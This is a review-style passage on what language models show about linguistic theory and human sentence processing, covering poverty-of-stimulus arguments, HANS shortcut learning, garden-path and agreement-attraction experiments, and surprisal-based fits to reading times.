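Linguists have a parallel dispute about whether the success of language models disproves a theory of grammar. Generative linguistics, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s, holds that children are born with a capacity specific to language, called Universal Grammar, which limits the grammars they can learn. One of its main supports is the "poverty of the stimulus" argument. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, discusses a version that can be simplified as follows:

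1. Children learn their first language either from data alone or with the help of innate knowledge.
2. A child learning from data alone could never learn anything for which crucial evidence was missing.
3. Children do learn such things.
4. Therefore, children have innate knowledge that helps them.

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi wrote that "modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". The models learn grammar by predicting text, without built-in grammatical rules, so they might seem to be a counterexample to the second premise.

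Hao calls this kind of reply the existence proof rebuttal and doubts that it works. A network's design makes some patterns easier to learn than others, so language models aren't blank slates and the first premise offers a false choice. The two sides also measure knowledge differently. Linguists ask whether a sentence is well formed, but researchers usually test whether a model gives the better of two sentences a higher probability. A model can pass by treating the bad sentence as less likely, without ruling it out.

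Linguists point out that children don't say things like "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" One would expect this error from a learner who forms questions by moving words around while ignoring sentence structure. Most language models don't move words, so there is little reason to expect the error from them, and passing a test for it proves little. Hao concludes that neither side can win because they work with incompatible concepts. That may be too pessimistic, since they could agree on better tests, but current models are weaker counterexamples than they first appear. A model that learned from trillions of words also doesn't show that anyone could learn the same grammar from the far fewer words a child hears.

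Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that a scientific theory must elucidate and explain, and that large language models largely fail to do either. They compare the models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre and predicted the planets' movements accurately by adding epicycles (circles upon circles). Enough epicycles can trace any path, so a good fit does not explain why planets move as they do.

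Comparing neural networks to epicycles assumes that both can fit any pattern equally well. Futrell and Mahowald reply that being able to represent every pattern doesn't mean learning every pattern equally easily. Large networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data, yet they tend to learn simple generalisations instead. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, adds that the objection would also count against generative grammar, since unrestricted grammatical rules can carry out any computation. Much of Chomsky's early work went into finding the right restrictions.

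Researchers can test the assumption that language models learn as people do by training them on "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language has. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) argues that models often learn these languages as well as real ones, and that the ones that are harder for them to learn are simply more complex or random. The argument is valid in form, because a model that learns as people do should have trouble with the same languages people do.

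This argument's premises are disputed. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2024 study they co-wrote, in which every impossible language tested was harder for the model than English. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. But a 2025 study by Ziv and colleagues reported that models often learn patterns unknown in human languages more easily than real ones.

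Other researchers reject generative grammar as the standard for judging models. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, observes that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't draw a sentence's grammatical tree. He thinks use is what matters, and that if a model uses language well without conforming to a theory of syntax, this casts doubt on the theory. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, draws on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who thought that a theory must be tested by using it to reconstruct what it describes. For example, chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen partly because they can make water from those elements.

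The chemical analogy works because the water that chemists make is the same substance as the water in a river. A language model reconstructs text, which is the right test if language is the totality of what people say and write, as Mańczak defined it. But linguists who study language as a capacity of the mind would need to reconstruct a speaker, and a system quite unlike a speaker could still produce good text.

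Chesi thinks many of Piantadosi's critics overlook the difference between a trained model and its design. A trained model corresponds to an adult's knowledge of a language, while its design and training procedure correspond to whatever enables a child to acquire that knowledge, which is what a linguistic theory is meant to describe. So a network's architecture could express a theory, even if its billions of connection strengths do not. Chesi denies that the success of language models refutes generative linguistics, but he also criticizes his own field. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2024), he urged generative linguists to adopt tools and practices from computational and experimental research.

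Chesi also wants to replace the vague demand for "genuine explanation" with a measurable standard. He illustrates the idea with two grammars from Chomsky. The first has the rules X → Y W B and X → Y W, and the second has X → B W Y and X → Y W. They are equally long, but only the first captures that B is optional, and it can be shortened to the single rule X → Y W (B). Chomsky used the example to argue that size is not what matters. Chesi replies that size does identify the better grammar if one compares the compressed versions. By this standard, a trained network would be an extremely long theory, though its architecture might be a short one.

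### Futrell and Mahowald's middle position

Futrell and Mahowald reject the claims that language models make linguistic theory obsolete and that they are irrelevant to it. They propose using them as "model systems", somewhat as biologists use fruit flies. They also see the models as a proof of concept for usage-based theories, which hold that grammar emerges from the statistics of how people use language. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with 25 commentaries.

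Some commentators thought the middle position concealed a more extreme one. Rawski and Heinz called its centrism an illusion. Resnik judged that the term "model systems" does not fit language models at any of Marr's levels, and that they are good candidates for tools but not for cognitive models. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) called language models "useless for linguistics". They argued that the models are probabilistic and need vast amounts of data to analyse strings of words, whereas human language rests on an internal system that generates hierarchical structures.

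In their April 2026 response, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald attribute many of the objections to what they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structural representations.
2. Language models are statistical models trained on surface strings of words.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of surface strings can't capture such a system.
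4. Therefore, language models don't model language.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the second premise, because what models learn from doesn't determine what they can represent. Children learn language from sounds but can represent more than sounds. Probabilistic models can represent structure too. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, assigns probabilities to sentences and describes their hierarchy of phrases. Chomsky wrote that any statistical model would treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", as equally remote from English. As Hao notes, however, most language models give the first a higher probability.

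This reply shows only that language models could represent grammar, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Futrell and Mahowald cite one by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on English-like text in which every verb was right next to its subject. Matching the verb to the nearest noun would have fitted this text just as well as matching it to the subject. But in tests where other words came between subject and verb, the models preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are".

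The reply also doesn't apply to every critic. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that Resnik and Nair and Phillips don't dismiss the models as mere string statistics. These critics ask what justifies a conclusion about human mechanisms, and so far the main answer is the expectation that hard problems have similar solutions.

Futrell and Mahowald argue that learning doesn't require hard limits on which grammars a learner can consider, since softer preferences, many of them not specific to language, may be enough. Rawski and Heinz object that every learner has a hard limit, because it can consider only computable hypotheses, and that a network's preferences are specific to its architecture. The response is that "hard limit" and "specific" in this sense apply to all learners and so don't distinguish between them. A network's preferences are domain-general in the ordinary sense, since they don't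 restrict it to learning language.

Futrell and Mahowald describe a second common error, the "As Good As it Gets Assumption", which treats the present limits of language models as permanent. They recall Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's 1988 critique of an early network that learned English past tenses. Much of the critique concerned the network's odd way of coding sounds, which later networks abandoned. Similarly, today's research relies heavily on written English and on models trained on far more words than a child hears, but neither is necessary.

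This is a fair reply to claims about what language models could never show, but a weaker one to claims about what they already show. It also lets people excuse almost any failure by promising better models. Futrell and Mahowald do accept that some results would be informative, such as finding that models can't learn certain structures from a human amount of text.

McCoy (2026), in *Not-So-Strange Love*, raises a separate objection to their claim about usage-based theories, arguing that neural networks can embody generative theories just as well. In a 2020 experiment, he and his colleagues started with a generative theory of the syllable structures a language can have. They trained a network on many artificial languages that fit the theory, which biased it toward learning such languages. The network could then learn a new syllable pattern from 100 examples, compared with 20,000 for a standard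 network, and could handle longer words than any it had seen. It could also learn languages that are impossible under the theory, but only with far more data.

McCoy infers that the success of language models doesn't favor one school over the other, and that existing models may already have acquired some generative structure without anyone building it in. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this may have happened, and say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics. But they think the models' success so far should still raise confidence in the usage-based and connectionist traditions, whose supporters had bet on learning from the statistics of language. It is reasonable to conclude that these traditions made the better bet about machines, but the models' success is only indirect evidence about how children learn.

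### Proofs of possibility

*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, June 2026) proposes a more exact account of what a "proof of concept" proves. It distinguishes between explaining how something could happen and explaining how it actually happens.

They illustrate the difference with the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind, say fewer than a third. The counters ended up in separate clusters. The model undermined the belief that segregation requires strong racial prejudice or systematic discrimination, although Schelling did not show that real cities became segregated in this way, and his grid hardly resembles a city.

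Language models can also provide evidence against claims of the form "nobody could learn this without that". If a model learns a grammatical pattern without an innate constraint that was thought necessary, we should be less confident that the constraint is necessary, even if the model is nothing like a brain. Suzuki and Sugawara add that the scenario must be credible given what researchers know about language and learning. The experiment by Ahuja and colleagues is useful here because it specifies what evidence was missing from the training text. A commercial model trained on much of the internet supports a much vaguer claim, since it is hard to say what evidence it lacked.

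On this view, Piantadosi mistakes a demonstration of what is possible for a discovery about people, while critics like Kodner and colleagues wrongly dismiss the demonstration because it isn't such a discovery. This assessment seems right, though it leaves the models with a modest role. Once researchers accept that a pattern can be learned without some constraint, further models that learn it add little, and researchers still don't know whether children have the constraint.

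Suzuki and Sugawara regard the difference between the two kinds of explanation as one of degree and take two conditions for an actual explanation from Cao and Yamins. First, a model must receive the same kind of input as people, do the relevant task and broadly predict how people behave. Language models only partly meet this condition, because they usually learn from far more text than children do and underestimate how hard some ambiguous sentences are to read. Second, the model's internal activity must map onto a brain by the same kind of transformation that maps one person's brain onto another's. Scientists can compare a vision network's layers with a known sequence of brain areas, but they have no such reference for language. A 2016 survey found that neuroscientists disagreed even on how to define Broca's area and Wernicke's area, the two classic language regions.

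## Experiments with constructed sentences

A crude method of understanding gives the same answer as a good one on most sentences. A reader who ignored word order could still guess who did the biting in "The dog bit the postman". Researchers therefore write sentences on which the two methods give different answers, so that a model that uses the crude method will probably fail.

### The HANS test

In natural language inference, a model judges whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a large dataset for this task, had learned the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

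The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". A model can get this pair right with the shortcut of predicting entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the second sentence. But the premise also contains all the words of "The doctor paid the actor", which does not follow. To get this second pair right, a model must use the grammar of the passive, which shows that the doctor received the money. MNLI provided little training signal for this, since 2,158 of its training examples fitted the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

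McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 examples of each. The shortcut gives the right answer on only half of the examples. Some templates target narrower versions of the shortcut. For instance, a model might assume that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and so conclude from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced.

All four models did well on MNLI, with BERT scoring 84.1%. On HANS, they were almost always right where the shortcut works. Where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%, though random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that simply swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

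People found HANS fairly hard too. Ninety-five online participants averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the online participants did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so the shortcut is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

Earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, so its failure did not mean that it knew no grammar. MNLI had apparently not taught it to use this information for inference. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, while its MNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. A model that relied on the shortcut therefore scored almost the same on MNLI as one that did not. Some of the improvement on HANS was superficial. In one version of the experiment, the added examples included passive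 sentences that did not entail the hypothesis but none that did, and BERT then got every passive sentence that did entail the hypothesis wrong.

Researchers call this kind of success "shortcut learning" or the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioners' body language. The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* cited reports of the effect in many other language datasets.

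These models date from 2018 and 2019. Futrell and Mahowald argue that today's models do not rely purely on shallow shortcuts and have clearly mastered normal usage, which includes passives like the one about the doctor. They compare two experiments on turning statements into questions. Recurrent networks trained only for that task learned a rule based on word order, but networks trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned one based on sentence structure. A high HANS score from a current model would still be weak evidence, because the test has been public since 2019 and training on similar examples is enough to pass it.

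Handmade tests also reveal only the failures their designers thought of. *Testing the limits of natural language models* (2022) makes this objection and proposes searching automatically for sentences on which models' predictions differ, then checking which model agrees with people.

### Minimal pairs

Minimal-pair tests such as BLiMP compare probabilities, so they need no instructions and work on base models. *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, 2020) used 34 such tests. In one, a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the reverse when the subject is "The key". The second condition rules out models that always give plural verbs the higher probability. A model gets credit for an item only if it meets all the conditions, and guessing earns about 25%.

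Wilcox and colleagues then tested whether models with more grammatical knowledge were better at predicting how long people take to read ordinary text. They found no significant relationship after controlling for perplexity. Their models were small and trained on at most 42 million tokens, so the result may not hold for current ones. But there is no obvious reason to expect a different result, because a minimal pair tests only which of two sentences a model gives a higher probability, not how hard either is to read.

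### Garden-path sentences

"The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" is grammatical, but most readers have to reread it. They assume the girl fed the lamb until they reach "remained", which makes sense only if someone fed the lamb to her. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads readers towards the wrong analysis.

According to surprisal theory, the difficulty arises because "remained" is very unexpected at that point. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is unexpected enough to explain how much difficulty readers have.

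1. Two thousand people read sentences one word at a time, pressing a key to reveal each word, while a computer recorded the time between presses. Each person read 52 test sentences and 40 ordinary ones.
2. Each garden-path sentence had an unambiguous control, such as "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm". The extra time that people spent on the same words in the ambiguous version is the garden-path effect.
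3. The researchers used the ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time.
4. They applied this rate to the test sentences and compared the predicted effect with the real one.

If surprisal explains all of the difficulty, each bit of surprisal should add the same reading time in a garden-path sentence as anywhere else. On the word after "remained", readers took 202 milliseconds longer in the ambiguous version, but surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 model predicted a difference of 7 milliseconds. An older recurrent network did no better.

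The models also got the relative difficulty wrong. People had less trouble with "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" (150 milliseconds) and less still with "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" (64 milliseconds), but the models predicted similar effects for all three. Readers often misunderstood sentences of the first type. When Huang and colleagues asked questions like "Did the girl feed the lamb?", only 44% of answers were right, compared with 91% for ordinary sentences.

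One possible explanation is that a language model can keep several analyses of a sentence at once, whereas a person keeps only one or two. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with networks that predict a sentence's grammatical structure along with its words, which let them limit the number of analyses a network considered, from 1,000 down to 1. They also tried allowing only analyses in which the girl does the feeding. The predicted effects grew but were still far too small. Even under the wrong analysis, which makes "remained" ungrammatical, the networks gave the word too high a probability. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen found in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) that giving more weight to grammatical expectations does not make the predicted effects large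 enough either.

A study of eye movements, *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of where the missing time goes. In the key-press experiment, nobody could look back because each word disappeared when the next one appeared. Timkey, Huang and colleagues showed 368 people whole sentences and recorded where they looked. They then compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models with up to 12 billion parameters (connection strengths).

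| Average effect of the ambiguity in three garden-path constructions | Readers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the critical word before moving forward | 17 ms longer | 12 ms longer (GPT-2) |
| Looking back from the critical word | 92% more often | 8% more often (largest prediction) |
| After looking back from the next word, time until moving past it | 584 ms longer | 29 ms longer (largest prediction) |

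Surprisal predicted reading times quite well when readers kept reading forward, but badly when they looked back. Assuming a steeper relationship between surprisal and time would not help. When a word had a surprisal of 12 to 15 bits, readers who then looked back from the following word took about 800 milliseconds to get past it in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. No single rule that assigns more time to higher surprisal can fit both results. Under the original rule, even with generous assumptions, the critical word would have to be about 34 bits more surprising in the ambiguous sentence than in its control, or about 17 billion times less probable. The model used for this calculation gave no word in the test sentences a surprisal above 25 bits.

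These results suggest that a language model's expectations may resemble a reader's fairly closely, and that surprisal leaves out the effort of noticing and repairing a mistake. If so, the fault lies less with the models than with the assumption that surprisal accounts for all of a reader's effort. None of the models was a current frontier system, but larger models with more training data predicted smaller effects, so there is little reason to expect scale to solve the problem.

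Language models may still misinterpret these sentences. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) cites a study in which four models made parsing errors similar to people's. A model can have low surprisal at "remained" and still answer incorrectly when asked who fed the lamb.

### Nested clauses and agreement errors

The sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt" is grammatical. The dog chased the cat, the cat loved the rat, and the rat ate the malt. Readers often cannot work out what ate the malt, and they slow down at "ate". According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, the probabilities from language models fail to predict this slowdown. The paper attributes this to the models' near-perfect memory for earlier words.

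In agreement attraction, people match a verb to the wrong noun. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes it in both speaking and reading. Speakers asked to complete "The key to the cabinets" often say "are" instead of "is". Readers normally slow down at a verb that doesn't agree with its subject, but a nearby plural noun makes the error somewhat less noticeable, so they slow down less at "are" in "The key to the cabinets are on the table" than in "The key to the cabinet are on the table".

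*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* reports that Transformers make far fewer attraction errors than people, and gives "The keys on the table is rusty" as a sentence that people accept. The example is odd because its subject is plural, and according to *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), attraction in human readers appears only in ungrammatical sentences with a singular subject, such as "The slogan on the posters were".

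Transformers show the effect under the same conditions as people, though it seems to be milder. In that paper's experiment, a misleading plural noun lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits when the subject was singular, making the verb about five times as probable. The effect was much smaller when the subject was plural, and there was no evidence of it in grammatical sentences. The models can still have a low error rate, because a wrong verb can become five times as probable and remain much less probable than the right one.

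Some models miss agreement errors more often than people do. In *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (2023), Google's T5 tended to accept ungrammatical sentences when a noun other than the subject agreed with the verb, while people mostly rejected them. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) observes that models have trouble with agreement in some of the structures that people find difficult, but suggests that the models may rely on specific word patterns instead of a general rule. If so, models and people could make similar errors for different reasons.

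### Competence and performance

A benchmark counts every mistake against a model, even mistakes that people also make. In the example below, people and three models judge whether sentences are grammatical, and half of the sentences contain a misleading noun. The figures are invented.

| | Ordinary sentences | Sentences with a misleading noun | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 80% | 89% |
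| Model A | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| Model B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Model C | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Model A is the most human-like of the three, although it would rank last on a leaderboard and Model B would rank first. Model C's average score is exactly the human average, but misleading nouns don't affect its accuracy. A model of human readers therefore has to make mistakes on the sentences that people get wrong, and training it to avoid those mistakes would raise its score but make it less human-like.

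Whether this matters depends on what the model is meant to represent. Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real situations, where people forget and get distracted. A speaker who says "The key to the cabinets are on the table" usually knows the rule and can correct the sentence. Likewise, most linguists hold that English grammar allows the sentence about the rat, and that readers struggle with it because their memory is limited. Model B could therefore be a good model of what people know about agreement, but it would be a poor model of how they read.

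Linguists more often use the distinction between competence and performance to argue that language models are irrelevant to competence. Models learn from what people have written, which is performance, so they might capture only patterns of usage. Millière thinks it is too early to dismiss models on these grounds. He argues that experiments that control a model's training data or alter its internal activity could help test theories of competence.

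People can also use the distinction to excuse failures. BERT had information about subjects and objects but did not use it on HANS, and a defender could call this a failure of performance. For this to be more than an excuse, the defender would have to say in advance what limits the model's performance and which sentences should therefore be hard for it. Psychologists can often do this for people, for example by predicting that another nested clause will make a sentence harder.

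### Direct questions or probabilities

Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, or ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. The two methods can give very different results for the same model. On a test with 50 grammatical sentences and an ungrammatical counterpart for each, a model that always answers "yes" is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. But the same model scores 100% on the comparison if it gives each grammatical sentence a higher probability than its counterpart.

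In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three language models direct questions and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied in 2024 that language models agree with human judgements on key grammatical constructions. Lupyan, who co-wrote the reply, says that surprisal reveals grammatical knowledge in base models even though they appear unable to make explicit judgements. He adds that GPT-4 was better than people at judging sentences by the standard rules of grammar. That result counters the finding of low accuracy, but it does not show that the model judges sentences as people do.

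Lupyan's preliminary tests suggest that judging grammar is a separate skill from knowing it. Base models could write an implausible sentence, such as one about a barking cat, but they struggled to write an ungrammatical or truly meaningless one on request. The ability seemed to emerge after a small amount of instruction tuning, even though the tuning data included no grammaticality judgements. At that stage, the models probably learned how to respond to requests about English grammar rather than the grammar itself.

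The dispute resumed in 2025, when Murphy, Leivada and colleagues argued that ChatGPT does not represent fundamental principles of linguistic structure. In one prompt, they asked for a tree diagram of "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", a doubly nested sentence like the one about the rat. In another, they asked models to pretend that "glart" means both a group of aliens and the act of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical.

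Futrell and Mahowald reply that even they, as professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer. It depends, for instance, on whether the new verb's subject is the person who pleases or the person who is pleased. When they tried the prompt on newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had wanted, with a caveat about this ambiguity. They don't recommend judging models by single prompts. Their main objection is that a model may answer questions about grammar using quite different processes from those it uses to write ordinary text, so failing to answer such questions would not show that it lacks grammar when it writes.

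This objection seems sound, but comparing probabilities has weaknesses too. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its meaning is, so the two sentences in a pair have to be very similar. As Hao observed, a model can also give the better sentence a higher probability without ruling out the worse one. So although direct questions can underestimate a model's knowledge, comparisons can make that knowledge look more like a person's than it is.

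A fair test also requires giving models and people similar instructions and practice. Earlier work had concluded that models handle nested sentences less reliably than people, but only the people had received instructions and training. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen gave large models a short prompt with some examples, and they outperformed the people. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people might have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences before they had practised.

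Practice can also hide a difficulty that researchers want to measure, because readers get used to a strange construction after seeing it several times. Huang and colleagues therefore showed each person only four sentences of any one type. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), each participant sees only one sentence for each of seven difficult structures, either the hard sentence or an easier version of it, followed by one comprehension question. The models answer the same questions, so the task is the same for both, though the models have read far more English than any participant.

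## Reading times on ordinary text

Garden-path sentences and doubly nested clauses are rare outside experiments. A model that fails on them might still predict how people read a newspaper, where most words are easy and reading times vary much less. Ordinary text also yields hundreds of thousands of measurements, enough to rank many models. Researchers have used these data to test whether models that predict words better also predict reading times better.

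### How researchers measure the fit

Surprisal theory makes predictions about effort, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore measure time, either by self-paced reading, the key-press method from the garden-path experiments, or by eye tracking. Eye tracking gives several measures for each word:

- First fixation duration is the length of the first look at the word.
- Gaze duration is the time from when the eyes first land on the word until they leave it.
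- Go-past duration also includes any time spent looking back before the eyes move past the word.
- Total reading time adds up every look at the word, including later visits.

Many English studies use the same two collections. The Natural Stories Corpus has self-paced reading times from 181 people for ten stories, about 10,000 words in all. The Dundee Corpus has eye-movement recordings from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials, or about 51,500 words.

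To score a language model, researchers usually proceed as follows.

1. They run the model on the text and compute the surprisal of every word. If the model splits a word into pieces, they add up the surprisals of the pieces.
2. They discard unhelpful data, such as words that a reader skipped and implausibly long times.
3. They fit a baseline regression, a formula that predicts reading time from a word's length and frequency.
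4. They fit a second regression that also includes surprisal.
5. They measure how much better the second regression predicts the times.

The second regression looks roughly like this:

time(*wₜ*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · length(*wₜ*) + *b*₂ · log frequency(*wₜ*) + *b*₃ · surprisal(*wₜ*) + the same three terms for earlier words + error

The terms for earlier words account for slowing that carries over from one word to the next. Long and rare words take longer to read anyway and tend to have high surprisal, so without the baseline, a model would get credit for effects of length and frequency that have little to do with context.

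The score is the average gain in log-likelihood per measurement:

ΔLL = (1/*N*) Σ [log *p*(timeₜ | with surprisal) − log *p*(timeₜ | baseline)]

Here *N* is the number of reading times, and each *p* is the probability density that a regression assigns to an observed reading time. Papers call this gain psychometric predictive power, but a plainer name is reading-time fit. Adding any variable can improve a regression's fit to its training data, so careful studies test on other data. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) divides its data into ten parts and predicts each part with regressions fitted to the other nine.

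A language model can underestimate reading times when it predicts a word better than the reader does. Suppose a model reaches the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo" and gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/2, which is a surprisal of 1 bit. A reader who barely remembers the name gives it a probability of 1/64, or 6 bits. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds to reading time, the reader slows down by 24 milliseconds, but the model's surprisal predicts a slowdown of only 4.

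Suppose also that length and frequency alone predict 276 milliseconds for this word, and that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. An error then lowers the log-likelihood by error² / (2 × 100²).

| Regression | Predicted time | Actual time | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | 276 ms | 300 ms | – |
| With the model's surprisal (1 bit) | 280 ms | 300 ms | 0.009 |
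| With the reader's surprisal (6 bits) | 300 ms | 300 ms | 0.029 |

The model that predicts the text better improves predictions of reading times less. If a sentence had been easier for the reader than the model predicted, a better model would have produced the larger improvement.

### When better prediction meant better fit

In 2018 people were still much better than language models at predicting the next word, so there was reason to hope that better models would be more like human readers. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, tested this with seven models trained on about 0.8 billion words of news. Four were n-gram models, which predict each word from at most four preceding words. One was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that processes text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The other two combined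 the LSTM's probabilities with those of an n-gram model. They tested the models on 289,726 gaze durations from the Dundee Corpus.

| Model | Perplexity | Total gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2-gram | 291 | 151 |
| 3-gram | 191 | 218 |
| 5-gram | 169 | 228 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 |
| Best mixture | 73 | 284 |

A linear relationship with perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation in fit across all seven models. The LSTM was an exception, predicting text far better than the 5-gram model but reading times hardly any better. With the best mixture, readers spent about 0.9 milliseconds longer on a word for each additional bit of its surprisal, and 1.4 milliseconds longer on the next word, so the 4 milliseconds in the Tupelo example is on the high side.

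In 2020, Wilcox and colleagues extended the test to three collections of reading times and more than two dozen models, including small Transformers. Models with lower perplexity again generally fitted reading times better. N-gram models again did better than their perplexity would suggest, and on the Dundee Corpus some of them fitted reading times better than neural models with half their perplexity.

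*Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (2021), by Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues, reported the first clear exception to the pattern. It compared models with gaze durations in English and Japanese, and in Japanese a lower perplexity did not mean a better fit. Japanese readers found some parts of a sentence much harder than others, but as training made the models better at predicting text, their surprisal varied less between those parts. The result could also have been partly technical, because the Japanese reading times were for phrase-sized units while the models predicted smaller pieces.

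### The reversal

Researchers soon found a reversal in English too. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), Oh and Schuler tested 17 Transformers from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, the open GPT-Neo family and Meta's OPT family, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. After exclusions, they had 770,102 self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and 195,507 go-past durations from Dundee, and they used half of each set in the main comparison. Within every family, on both collections, each larger model fitted the reading times worse than the one before, although the larger models had lower perplexity.

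The baseline in this study left out word frequency, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because an earlier study of the four GPT-2 models included frequency and found the same order. The result also does not seem to come from models having seen the test texts during training. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that such leakage is not the cause and reports that the effect also appears in models trained on text from which researchers had filtered out the test passages.

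Despite the reversal, the large models generally fitted reading times better than the small models from the 2020 study when Oh and Schuler ran both through the same analysis. Factors other than perplexity also matter, since OPT models had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of about the same size but generally fitted better.

Oh and Schuler then looked for the words whose reading times larger models predicted worst. Names were the worst in both collections and for all three families, followed by other nouns and by adjectives. The larger the model, the more it underestimated how long people spent on these words. For example, a large model can be nearly certain that "Presley" will follow "Elvis". But earlier experiments had found that people take longer to read names than ordinary nouns such as "singer".

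Larger models also made the regressions overestimate the time people spent on some grammatical words, such as "would" and "and". This is a side effect of fitting a single rate, in milliseconds per bit, to all words. A higher rate could correct surprisal values that were too low by the same factor for every word, but not values that are too low for some kinds of words and right for others. Suppose "would" has a surprisal of 3 bits for both the reader and the large model, but "Tupelo" has 6 bits for the reader and only 1 for the model. At the true rate of 4 milliseconds per bit, the prediction for "would" is right and the one for "Tupelo" is 20 milliseconds too low. If the regression raises the rate to 6, the prediction for "Tupelo" is still 18 milliseconds too low, and the one for "would" is now 6 milliseconds too high.

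*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) describes a common assumption in applying surprisal theory, that the probabilities that matter are those of the process that generated the text. If so, a more powerful model should come closer to the right surprisal values and therefore fit reading times better. The reversal counts against this assumption, but not necessarily against surprisal theory itself. A reader's effort could depend on how surprising a word is to that reader, and a model that predicts the text better than any reader would then give the wrong values.

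The reversal also concerns only a model's final output probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) instead computes surprisal from a large model's inner layers and reports better fits.

### Where the decline begins

The studies up to 2020 used small models trained on little text, and the later ones used large models trained on much more, so it was unclear which difference mattered. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, separated the effects of model size and amount of training text using Pythia, a set of models whose developers had saved copies at many points during training. Eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order.

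On both Natural Stories and Dundee, most of the models fitted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. Model size made no systematic difference at that point. Fit then declined with further training, and by the end every model fitted worse than the next smaller one. Training on far more text therefore seems to be the main cause of the decline, and size matters because a larger model can make more use of the extra text.

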